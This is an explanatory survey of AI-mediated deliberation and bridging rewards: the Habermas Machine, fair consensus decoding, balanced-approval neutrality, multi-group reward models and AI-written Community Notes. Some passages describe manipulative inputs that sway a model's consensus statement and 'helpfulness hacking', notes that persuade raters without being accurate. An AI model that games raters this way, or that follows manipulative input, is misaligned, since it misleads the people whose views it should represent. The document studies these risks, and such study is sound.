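Many of the same researchers developed a successor, the Habermas Machine, and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree. It again uses one version of Chinchilla to write candidate statements and another to predict each member's reaction, but it converts the predictions into each member's ranking of the candidates and selects a statement by a simulated election.

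*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, explains that this change avoids comparing how strongly different people feel, since such comparisons are questionable and people might exploit them by exaggerating. Rankings also avoid the problem with the reward model's scores, because adding 3 to all of a member's scores doesn't change that member's ranking.

The essay gives the Schulze method as the voting rule. This method compares the statements in pairs and counts how many members rank each one above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins. If none does, the method also considers indirect wins through a chain of statements, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest win. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. A beats C through B with a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength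 of only 4. A also stays ahead of B, so A wins.

Tessler and colleagues wanted a voting rule that keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Imagine that three members of a group of five prefer a compromise to a one-sided statement, and the model has written the compromise in three slightly different ways. If each member voted for one statement, the three versions could get one vote each and lose to the one-sided statement, which would get two. Under the Schulze method, each version beats the one-sided statement by 3 to 2, so one of them wins.

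This rule does not reward agreement across a divide. Suppose three of five members rank a one-sided statement first and a compromise second, while the other two rank the compromise first and the one-sided statement last. The one-sided statement wins 3 to 2, although everyone ranks the compromise first or second. Max-min agreement would probably favour the compromise. Any bridging by the Habermas Machine must therefore come largely from the candidate statements it writes and the revisions that follow.

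In the experiments, groups of about five spent roughly 15 minutes on each question. After writing their opinions, the members ranked several statements from the machine, and the same voting rule picked a winner from these real rankings. Each member then wrote a private critique of the winner. The machine used the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

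Participants preferred the revised statement in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have done so only because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people. After writing critiques, these participants ranked statements that took the critiques into account above statements that ignored them. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for length, so the content of the critiques did improve the statements.

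### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues also recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. Neither statement went through a round of critiques.

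The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for those written by trained amateurs, and participants tended to rate longer statements more highly. Their stronger endorsement of the machine's statements remained after an adjustment for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view, but found no significant difference in fairness to the opinions, inclusion of the minority view or tendency to polarise. So the machine had a modest advantage over the amateurs. It also took seconds, while they took several minutes, and Tessler and colleagues consider this difference in speed more important than the difference in quality. The study did not include professional mediators.

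### Changes of opinion

Participants reported their positions before and after the discussions. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average in the main experiments. When one person in a group of five moves from the minority to the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five discussions. In the first main experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

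In another 75 groups, people rated each other's opinions without mediation, and agreement did not change, so reading other people's views was not enough by itself to increase agreement. The increase may not require an AI mediator, though, because opinions also converged in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew more often (29 to 32 per cent of rounds) than the minority did (20 to 26 per cent). To check whether the statements had favoured the majority, Tessler and colleagues used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, then measured its position on a line between agreement and disagreement with the proposal. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave the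 minority more than its proportional influence.

This measurement is rough, since the positions of participants' written opinions explained only 41 per cent of the variation in the positions they reported. It also captures only what a statement contains, and a statement can include a minority's views without satisfying that minority.

### A citizens' assembly

For a more representative test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Every group discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. Agreement within groups rose as before, and opinion shifted consistently across groups on five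 questions:

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts was weaker, and the whole analysis was exploratory. Views on Brexit did not change.

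A mediator that moves opinion in the same direction in many separate groups could be introducing bias. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards a proposal when more of the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. However, the estimate was positive and came from only about 125 discussions, so a small effect remains possible. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies usually hear, and the machine does not check facts, so an error shared by a group may end up in a well-written statement.

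### Criticism and replies

*Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the study, accepts its statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational parts of democratic participation. Each participant dealt privately with the machine and never spoke to the others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* takes up the same objection, citing Sætra (2024), and concedes that online mediation may struggle to build trust and empathy, but leaves open whether a good proposal needs them. Public decisions also affect many people who could never attend a meeting, and software could include more of them.

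The essay adds that most participants in the Habermas Machine study felt they had influenced the result and that few felt pressured to adopt a view. These answers are encouraging but do not settle the disagreement, because Tessler and colleagues did not compare the machine with face-to-face deliberation.

Another criticism, which the essay attributes to Lazar and Manuali (2024), is that the reward model may predict rankings less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. Equal votes are fair only if the predictions are equally accurate for everyone. The essay proposes showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, or asking them further questions when the prediction is uncertain. The members' real votes already provide some protection, but members can vote only on the statements selected by the simulated election.

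The essay also considers much larger groups, where it warns that maximising endorsement might produce short, bland statements. A thousand residents could instead sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the machine finding a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and then for all ten clusters. A known weakness of repeated majority voting in such a structure is that a minority can determine the result. If six of the ten members decide the statement at a table, six tables decide for a cluster and six clusters decide the final statement, then 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of the thousand residents could be enough. Critiques at each level would make this worst case less likely, but the example suggests that a rule which protects minorities matters more as the number of levels grows.

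### Building fairness into each word

Both DeepMind systems write complete statements before they apply a rule for combining preferences. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that the language model then determines which compromises are available through a process nobody can inspect. They instead apply a welfare function as the model writes the text.

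A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Blair and Larson represent each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. If this model gives a token a high probability, they treat the token as fitting the person's view. They add the logarithms of the token probabilities to get the person's utility for the whole text, which ranks texts in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. They aim to find the text with the highest minimum utility across participants.

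Picking the best next token each time can lead to evasive writing. Suppose a statement begins "The city should", and the next word is either "consider" or "charge". The probabilities below are invented:

| | Participant A | Participant B | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consider" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "charge" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "consider" and its best continuation | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.12 |
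| "charge" and its best continuation | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.18 |

A method that looks only at the next word picks "consider", while one that looks a step further picks "charge" because the continuation adds an exemption that participant B wants. Blair and Larson tested two methods that look ahead. Finite lookahead compares every continuation up to a few tokens long, adds the first token of the best one, and repeats. Beam search keeps several of the best partial texts and extends them in parallel.

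Blair and Larson measured success by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. They calculated it for each participant's model and took the highest value, which belongs to the participant whose view the text fits worst. In the main test, on three questions from the Habermas Machine data, beam search scored 2.87 and finite lookahead 4.18. Selecting the best of four complete statements scored 6.35, and a version of the Habermas Machine built from a prompted model scored 9.67.

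A larger test on five questions gave a different result. Google's language model Gemma wrote the statements, and Blair and Larson scored them using both Gemma and Meta's Llama, which had played no part in the writing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then ranked the six methods' statements from each participant's point of view. The last column shows the worst rank from any participant's point of view, averaged over the runs. Lower numbers are better in every column, and the table omits one of the methods, best-of-10.

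| Method | Perplexity by Gemma | Perplexity by Llama | Worst rank by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 statements | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 5 statements | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Selecting the best of 50 complete statements did best on every measure. Beam search beat selecting the best of five when Gemma did the scoring but clearly lost when Llama did, so it may have found wording that suited Gemma in particular. Widening the beam from four partial texts to eight worsened the average results.

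No people rated any of these statements. Blair and Larson compared the probabilities with ratings from 42 people who had written about abortion and found a correlation that was "still somewhat low", though it rose when the model was given more of each person's opinion. Perplexity favours predictable wording, whether or not participants would like it. The Habermas Machine's low scores therefore do not mean that people would reject its statements, especially as that system does not select for perplexity. All the search methods maximised the minimum, so the tests do not resolve the question raised by Bakker and colleagues' null result of whether a different welfare function would produce noticeably different statements.

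Blair and Larson have a stronger theoretical result for a system that may choose its statement by lottery. They select the probabilities that maximise the Nash welfare of the participants' expected utilities. If 70 people value only statement A and 30 value only statement B, the best lottery picks A with a probability of 0.7 and B with a probability of 0.3. This lottery is in the ex-ante core, which means that no part of the group could do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and using it as it liked. The lottery is fair to the groups in advance, but it may not find common ground, because it can still produce a statement that 30 or even 70 per cent of the group reject. Calculating it also requires a list of the possible statements, and their number grows too quickly with length for the list to be complete.

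### Manipulated inputs

All these systems read text from people who have an interest in the result. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments to test whether a participant could influence a consensus statement by submitting text meant to manipulate the model instead of an honest opinion. He found that, with several widely available language models, a single such input could often change the position a statement took. The models were most vulnerable when opinions were evenly balanced, so the risk is greatest on the contested questions for which people most want a mediator.

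Defences reduced the problem but did not remove it. They also changed the position of some statements when nobody had attempted manipulation, and people who know how a defence works may find ways around it. The models in these tests wrote a single statement, whereas the Habermas Machine selects among candidates and has participants vote. Those steps might stop some manipulated statements, since participants can vote against a text that misrepresents them, but only if the machine also offers a better one.

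## Cross-group approval as a training target for an assistant's answers

When a system writes a consensus statement for a group, the people whose approval it needs are known, because every member has submitted an opinion and will read the result. An AI assistant usually answers one person. If that person asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, most supporters and opponents of the charge will never see the answer. To train the assistant on a bridging objective, developers have to predict what those people would think of its answers.

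### Maximum equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes training an assistant to give answers to controversial questions that as many people as possible on each side would approve, with the same percentage approving on every side. People approve of an answer if they would call it a fair representation of their view among others. The idea borrows from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all the main parties to a dispute accept as an accurate account of their views. Stray rejects the simpler objective of training an assistant to have no effect on people's opinions, because that assistant would have to withhold any good argument that might change a user's mind.

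Stray calls this maximum equal approval. Approval may be low even for the best answer, since people with strong views tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them. He suggests that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might be approved by only 20 per cent of each side.

Taken literally, the demand for equality can reject an answer that both sides like better. Suppose one answer has approval rates of 0.70 and 0.65, and another has 0.60 on both sides. Only the second satisfies the condition. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoid this problem by choosing in two steps:

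1. Keep only the answers on the Pareto frontier, meaning those for which no other answer does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The answer with 0.70 and 0.65 eliminates the one with 0.60 and 0.60.
2. From the remaining answers, choose the one with the smallest imbalance between the sides.

They consider three alternative measures of imbalance: the gap between the two scores, the absolute value of the logarithm of their ratio, and the negative of the lower score. Using the negative of the lower score makes the second step the maximin rule.

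If the frontier is a continuous curve from answers that one side prefers to answers that the other prefers, it crosses the line of equal approval exactly once. All three measures then select the crossing point. Suppose the answer there scores 0.65 with both sides. If another answer had a higher minimum, it would score above 0.65 with both sides, and the first answer would not be on the frontier.

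With a short list of candidates, there may be no answer exactly on the line, and the measures can favor different answers. Suppose two answers score (0.60, 0.62) and (0.90, 0.61). Neither eliminates the other, since each scores higher with one group. The first has the smaller gap, but choosing it would give up 30 points of approval from one group to gain one point from the other. Maximin avoids this by choosing the second, which has the higher minimum, and it doesn't require finding the frontier first.

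Selecting by the gap gives the same winner as maximin among the invented answers about charging drivers. The vague answer wins among the original four, and the fifth answer wins once it is available.

### Approval on 20 American issues

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 US policy issues that depend largely on values, including abortion, gun control and deportation. For each issue they collected ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, with wording that ranged from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. They generated eight answers to each question, aiming for about 150 words each. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs.

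The 7,434 US participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it. The main results use their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). The scores are averages, not approval rates, so a side in which everyone chose "agree" would score 0.75.

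| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Chosen as maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% of issues | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
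| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer came closest to equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Choosing the answer with the highest score from its less approving side (maximin), instead of the one with the smallest gap between the sides, gave almost the same result. Claude gained one win and Gemini lost one.

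The choice of welfare function would also have made little difference on these averages. If both sides count equally, the balanced answer has the highest average, product and minimum. If the sides are weighted by their share of the population, the balanced answer still has the highest average unless one side is a large majority. GPT's default overtakes it when liberals make up more than about 73 per cent of the population, and the conservative answer does when conservatives make up more than about 78 per cent.

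Each side rated balanced answers about 0.06 points lower than answers written from its own perspective. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on moving police funding to social services. When participants rated fairness instead, the average drop was at most 2 per cent, so some evidently considered the balanced answer fair but still liked it less. Participants rarely disliked balanced answers strongly, but those who did complained of false balance more often than critics of the default answers did. One objected that the question of school vouchers did not have two sides.

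The study is better suited to comparing types of answer than to finding the best answer to a particular question, because the 1,600 answers received fewer than 19 ratings each on average. Each type of answer received about 186 ratings per issue, or roughly 93 from each side if the sides were equal in size, so some of the small differences in balance may be due to chance. Participants also rated answers to other people's questions, which is the right way to test approval from outside the conversation but is weak evidence about whether the person who asked would be satisfied.

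### A reward model for each side

Stray and colleagues did not train a model. Stray's earlier article suggests how someone could, by predicting each side's approval and using the predictions in place of a standard reward model. A training loop would have four steps:

1. Ask people for their position on each question and their rating of several answers, then train one reward model per side to predict approval.
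2. Have the assistant write several answers to a prompt, and predict each side's approval of every answer.
3. Combine the predictions for each answer into a single reward, using a welfare function.
4. Make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, while penalising drift from the starting model. Then repeat with new prompts.

With *r*_A and *r*_B for the predicted approval in the two groups and *W* for the welfare function, the training maximises

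average of *W*(*r*_A, *r*_B) − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people rated, so without the penalty the assistant could drift towards strange answers that the reward models overrate.

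Parts of this loop already exist in research. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns a reward model for each of several groups, then trains for the group with the lowest reward. It infers the groups without asking raters which one they belong to, using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each rater's group and refitting each group's model. *Who Should We Listen to More* (2026) cites work by Zhong and colleagues (2024) that learns a reward for each party and trains one model under utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian welfare.

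Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on how badly a model trained on a single pooled reward serves a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters falls. They illustrate the problem with film reviews, where a majority preferred positive text and a minority preferred short text. Training on a single reward produced very positive text that did not meet the minority's preference for brevity.

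A designer using maximin must decide whether to take the minimum before or after averaging across answers. Suppose an assistant gives group A its favourite answer to half of all questions, with approval rates of 0.95 in A and 0.10 in B, and gives group B its favourite to the other half, with the rates reversed. Each group's average approval is 0.525. If the designer averages first and then takes the minimum, this assistant beats one whose every answer has 0.50 approval in both groups, even though each of its own answers has only 0.10 approval in one group. Taking the minimum for each answer before averaging avoids this.

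Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, find that the MaxMin method performs poorly when the group with the lowest reward is a minority. Their alternative learns traits that the groups' judgements share, instead of fitting each reward model separately, and won up to 20 per cent more comparisons. *MPO* (2025) notes that training on several competing rewards can be unstable and takes a lot of computation. A general-purpose assistant would need even more rewards, because the opposing sides change with the question. Most participants in the study by Stray and colleagues held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty fitted the usual left-right division poorly.

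### How much each group's approval counts

The welfare function determines what the assistant gains from pleasing each group slightly more. If *w* is group A's weight, differentiating the three rules gives these values for a small increase in approval:

| Rule | Value of more approval in A | Value of more approval in B |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: *w* × *r*_A + (1 − *w*) × *r*_B | *w* | 1 − *w* |
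| Log-Nash: *w* × log *r*_A + (1 − *w*) × log *r*_B | *w* / *r*_A | (1 − *w*) / *r*_B |
| Maximin: min(*r*_A, *r*_B) | 1 if A is lower, otherwise 0 | 1 if B is lower, otherwise 0 |

At an exact tie, maximin rewards only an increase in both groups' approval. Under log-Nash with equal weights, B's approval again counts 9.5 times as much as A's at the one-sided answer, but only 0.70 / 0.55 ≈ 1.27 times as much at the compromise, so the extra weight on B shrinks as its approval catches up. With population weights of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the ratio is 4.07 at the one-sided answer and 0.55 at the compromise, where a percentage point of approval in the larger group therefore counts nearly twice as much as one in the smaller group.

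The same effect appears when the assistant chooses between similar drafts. Suppose a revision lowers approval in A by five points and raises it in B by five. This raises the sum of the logarithms by 0.35 if the assistant starts from the one-sided answer, but by only 0.013 if it starts from the compromise. Under the utilitarian rule with population weights, the revision lowers the reward by 0.02 in both cases.

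Because Nash welfare is sensitive to small errors in predictions near zero, a developer could smooth the reward models' predictions, as Polis does with its approval rates, or set a minimum value for them.

Penalizing unequal approval can give the assistant the wrong incentive. Suppose the reward is the average approval minus a multiple λ of the gap between the groups. At λ = ½, this equals the minimum of the two rates. Above that, the assistant can raise its reward by lowering the more approving group's approval. Once λ exceeds 1.5, the answer with 0.60 approval from both groups scores higher than the one with 0.70 and 0.65. The frontier step in the definition by Stray and colleagues prevents this, but training scores only the answers the assistant writes, so the minimum is a safer reward than one that penalizes the gap.

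The drift penalty can matter as much as the welfare function. In theory, the model that maximises the objective gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The table applies this to the four invented answers, with β = 0.1 and a starting model that writes each of the first two answers 40 per cent of the time and each of the other two 10 per cent of the time.

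| Answer | Starting model | Utilitarian, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Log-Nash, equal weights | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 40% | 54% | under 1% | 1% |
| Compromise | 40% | 36% | 62% | 66% |
| Vague | 10% | 5% | 11% | 27% |
| Minority-favoured | 10% | 5% | 26% | 6% |

The vague answer has the highest minimum score, but the compromise remains more common after maximin training because its score is nearly as high and the starting model wrote it four times as often. The compromise is also the most common answer after log-Nash training, although the minority-favoured answer scores highest under that rule. The rewards have different scales, so the same β does not restrain each rule equally. A lower β would move more probability to each rule's highest-scoring answer.

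### Whose opinions reward models encode

Using a standard reward model still involves a choice about whose approval counts. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open-source reward models score the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups better than others, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best.

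Yang also tried to steer the models towards particular groups by changing the prompt, but found no evidence that this removed the models' biases. A developer therefore can't assume that one reward model, told to judge as a conservative and then as a liberal, can replace separate models trained on each side's ratings. The test was limited to a small selection of open-source models scoring short survey options, which differs from scoring full answers.

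### Consistency training

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, try to make models even-handed without asking either side for approval. They look for differences in how a model treats matched requests, such as a request to criticise Christianity and the same request about Islam. A model might answer one directly and hedge or refuse the other, even if neither answer looks biased on its own.

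They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with rewards from two model judges, on about 500 prompts for each:

- The sentiment judge places an answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by a model. The midpoint earns the highest reward, which the software multiplies by a separate reward for helpfulness.
- The helpfulness judge scores how directly and thoughtfully the model does what the user asked.

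With only one of the two judges, a model could sound balanced by hedging on everything or be helpful by adopting whatever slant the user wants. With both, the model's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent, higher than any of the leading models in the comparison. Its score on a separate test of even-handedness rose from 82 to 98 per cent.

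This method is much cheaper than collecting ratings from each side of every issue, but its standard of balance comes from the two example answers. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the examples are lopsided, the trained model will be too. They used a different model as the judge for the final tests, which reduces the risk that the training merely suited one judge. But no human raters took part, so the results don't establish that people on either side would find the answers fairer.

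Consistency and balanced approval can also favour different answers. A consistent assistant may write a forceful case for a road charge when asked, provided it would write an equally forceful case against one, but opponents of the charge might still disapprove of the first essay. Phan and colleagues count presenting both sides without a resolution as a form of excessive caution, yet the balanced answers that did best in the approval study had roughly that format. One version of Grok 4.1 had the highest combined consistency of the commercial models Phan and colleagues tested, while another reached the approval frontier on only 5 per cent of issues.

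Neither method guarantees that answers will stay balanced when prompts are unusual. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) found that alignment training had made Llama 3.1 8B's answers balanced but left a partisan pattern in its internal representations. Prompts that play on a user's partisan identity might reactivate that pattern.

### Public consensus on a model's principles

An earlier project applied a bridging score to the principles that govern an assistant's answers, rather than to the answers themselves. Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles, its "constitution". In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public help write one, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

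The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis to submit 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave, and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators reduced the list to 275 statements. Polis found two opinion groups, and the researchers selected statements by group-aware consensus.

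They stopped when the selected statements contained 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that a difference in length would not disrupt the training. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723. Since the score is a product, a statement could reach it with about 85 per cent approval in each group, or with full approval in one and 72 per cent in the other.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the score is stricter. If the two groups contain 70 and 30 per cent of the participants, and approve a statement at rates of 95 and 30 per cent, overall approval is about 76 per cent, but the score is only 0.285, far below the cut-off. The description is more accurate for minorities within each group, since a principle can pass even if 15 per cent of each group rejects it.

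Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the topic positively instead of refusing. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles, and people who agree on a principle, such as impartiality, can still disagree about which answers satisfy it.

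### Use in deployed assistants

As far as is publicly known, no developer trains a deployed assistant on a bridging reward. Stray (2025), in *Politically Neutral AI*, set out a plan to build a model whose answers get maximum equal approval, and wrote that no good implementation of a neutral system existed at the time. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic test their assistants for political bias, but Stray and colleagues describe these evaluations as proprietary, confined to the US liberal-conservative divide and lacking human ratings. Reinforcement learning from community feedback uses a related reward, but it trains models to write notes on posts, a narrower task than answering whatever a user asks.

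## AI-written notes judged by raters with different viewpoints

Since September 2025, X has used the Community Notes bridging score to decide which notes written by language models to show the public. Outside developers can run programs that write these notes, which go through the same rating process as notes written by people. Because the raters are volunteers judging notes on real posts, Community Notes allows tests of AI-written text that aren't possible in a survey with paid participants.

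### Merging notes for broader approval

Researchers first tried the idea away from the platform. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, looked at posts with several proposed notes, none of which had won enough support. They suspected that some of these notes sounded partisan and that others contained only part of the relevant information. Their software combined the notes on a post into a single "Supernote":

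1. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read the post and various selections of the existing notes, and wrote 100 candidates.
2. A second model predicted how a random sample of Community Notes contributors would rate each candidate. Its inputs were the post, the candidate, and each contributor's viewpoint factor and rater intercept.
3. The Community Notes scoring method converted the predicted ratings into a note intercept.
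4. The software removed candidates that were argumentative, speculative, too long or contained new links, and chose the one with the highest intercept from the rest.

De and colleagues trained the second model on 2.1 million past ratings. For each simulated contributor, the software drew a rating at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. If it had always used the most likely rating, a jury whose members each had a 60 per cent chance of answering "helpful" would have looked unanimous.

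In the main experiment, 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, compared Supernotes with the best existing notes. Each judged the notes on 12 posts from a set of 100. They preferred the Supernote 75.2 per cent of the time, and their ratings gave Supernotes an average intercept of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes.

That average was well below what the software had predicted. De and colleagues had used only posts whose Supernote had a predicted intercept above 0.40, the threshold for publication. Each note received only about five ratings, and the scoring model keeps a note's intercept close to zero when it has so few. Choosing the highest of 100 predictions also tends to favour candidates that the predictor overrates.

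In a second experiment, 20 people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates for the same posts and preferred the Supernote 61.5 per cent of the time. Choosing candidates by predicted score therefore helped, but the two results suggest that merging the notes helped more. Nobody retrained GPT-4o-mini, so the ratings affected which candidate the software chose but not how the model wrote.

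### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li, who now studies AI note writers at MIT, worked with members of X's Community Notes team and others on a more ambitious proposal. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both people and language models write notes, but only people rate them. Developers would then use the ratings to train the models, a process called reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of contributor would rate a new note, and the scoring method would turn those predictions into an expected note intercept, which would serve as the reward. The reward model resembles the simulated jury from the Supernotes experiment, but its predictions would be used to train the model that writes the notes.

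A simpler reward model would predict the intercept directly from the text. Li and colleagues prefer to predict individual ratings because this uses the varied judgements of the whole community, not just those of a small group of raters.

In the simplified scoring model from earlier, with μ at 0.5, a note that 20 raters on one side all call helpful has an intercept of 0.08. A note that 58 per cent of raters on each side call helpful has about the same intercept. A reward model trained on intercepts would therefore not distinguish between strong support from one side and modest support from both.

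Predicting individual ratings also provides more training data, since a note has only one intercept but may have hundreds of ratings. It lets a developer test every candidate note on the same simulated jury, whereas a real intercept depends on who happened to rate the note. But the predictions are less reliable when one side rarely rates a certain kind of note, because the model must extrapolate from that side's ratings of other notes.

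Li and colleagues warn that models trained this way could learn "helpfulness hacking", writing notes that persuade raters without being accurate. They also worry that AI-written notes could overwhelm the volunteers who rate them. X's system has several defences against this.

### Admission and quotas

Outside programs submit notes through X's AI Note Writer API, which also lets them fetch posts and see how their notes are doing. The first AI writer joined on 2 September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on Community Notes at X, explain how the company admits AI writers and limits their output in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

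A new writer first submits notes that the public and raters do not see. It gains admission when its latest 50 notes meet three conditions:

- At least 95 per cent have links that work.
- An automatic classifier clears at least 98 per cent of harassment or abuse.
- Enough of them score well on ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings to predict whether a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

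Of the 65 accounts that started this process, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 of those are still active.

After admission, a writer's quota of notes depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by all the notes counted. The main two-week calculation ignores notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, to avoid penalising writers for choosing obscure posts. The last column of the table shows how many more helpful than unhelpful notes a writer would produce each day if it used its full quota and kept the same hit rate.

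| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus unhelpful notes per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

New writers can submit ten notes a day, and a writer whose recent notes mostly fail may be limited to two. Human-written notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict were rated helpful 10.4 per cent of the time and unhelpful 9.0 per cent. An AI writer with the same record would have a hit rate of 1.4 per cent, the difference between the two, and could submit only five notes a day.

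Writers can raise their hit rate by writing better notes or by holding back weak ones. Suppose a program drafts 100 notes, ten of which would be rated helpful and none unhelpful. Submitting them all gives a hit rate of 10 per cent. If a filter discards 60 drafts, including two of the helpful ones, the remaining 40 have a hit rate of 20 per cent, and the program's daily limit rises from 50 notes to 500.

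X also controls which posts AI writers see. The smallest feed contains about 430 posts a day, each with several user requests for a note. The largest contains about 24,000, including posts with much weaker signs of demand, such as a user asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Only writers with good records can use the larger feeds, where posts appear sooner but fewer of them need a note.

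### The Community Writer

The most productive AI writer belongs to X itself. The Community Writer is open-source software that uses the public API and has to follow the same admission rules and quotas as other writers. Miller and colleagues describe five stages:

1. The Notable Post Model uses a post's content, author and engagement to predict whether it will receive a helpful note.
2. Two language models research the post and write up to three notes each. Grok 4.20, a commercial model, follows detailed instructions. CN Grok is a version of Grok with further training on Community Notes data.
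3. ClaimOpinion selects the best note from each model.
4. Several filters reject notes that are unlikely to succeed. One is a Grok model trained to predict whether a note will be rated helpful. Another compares the note with recent successes and failures, and a third checks its sources against any images or video in the post.
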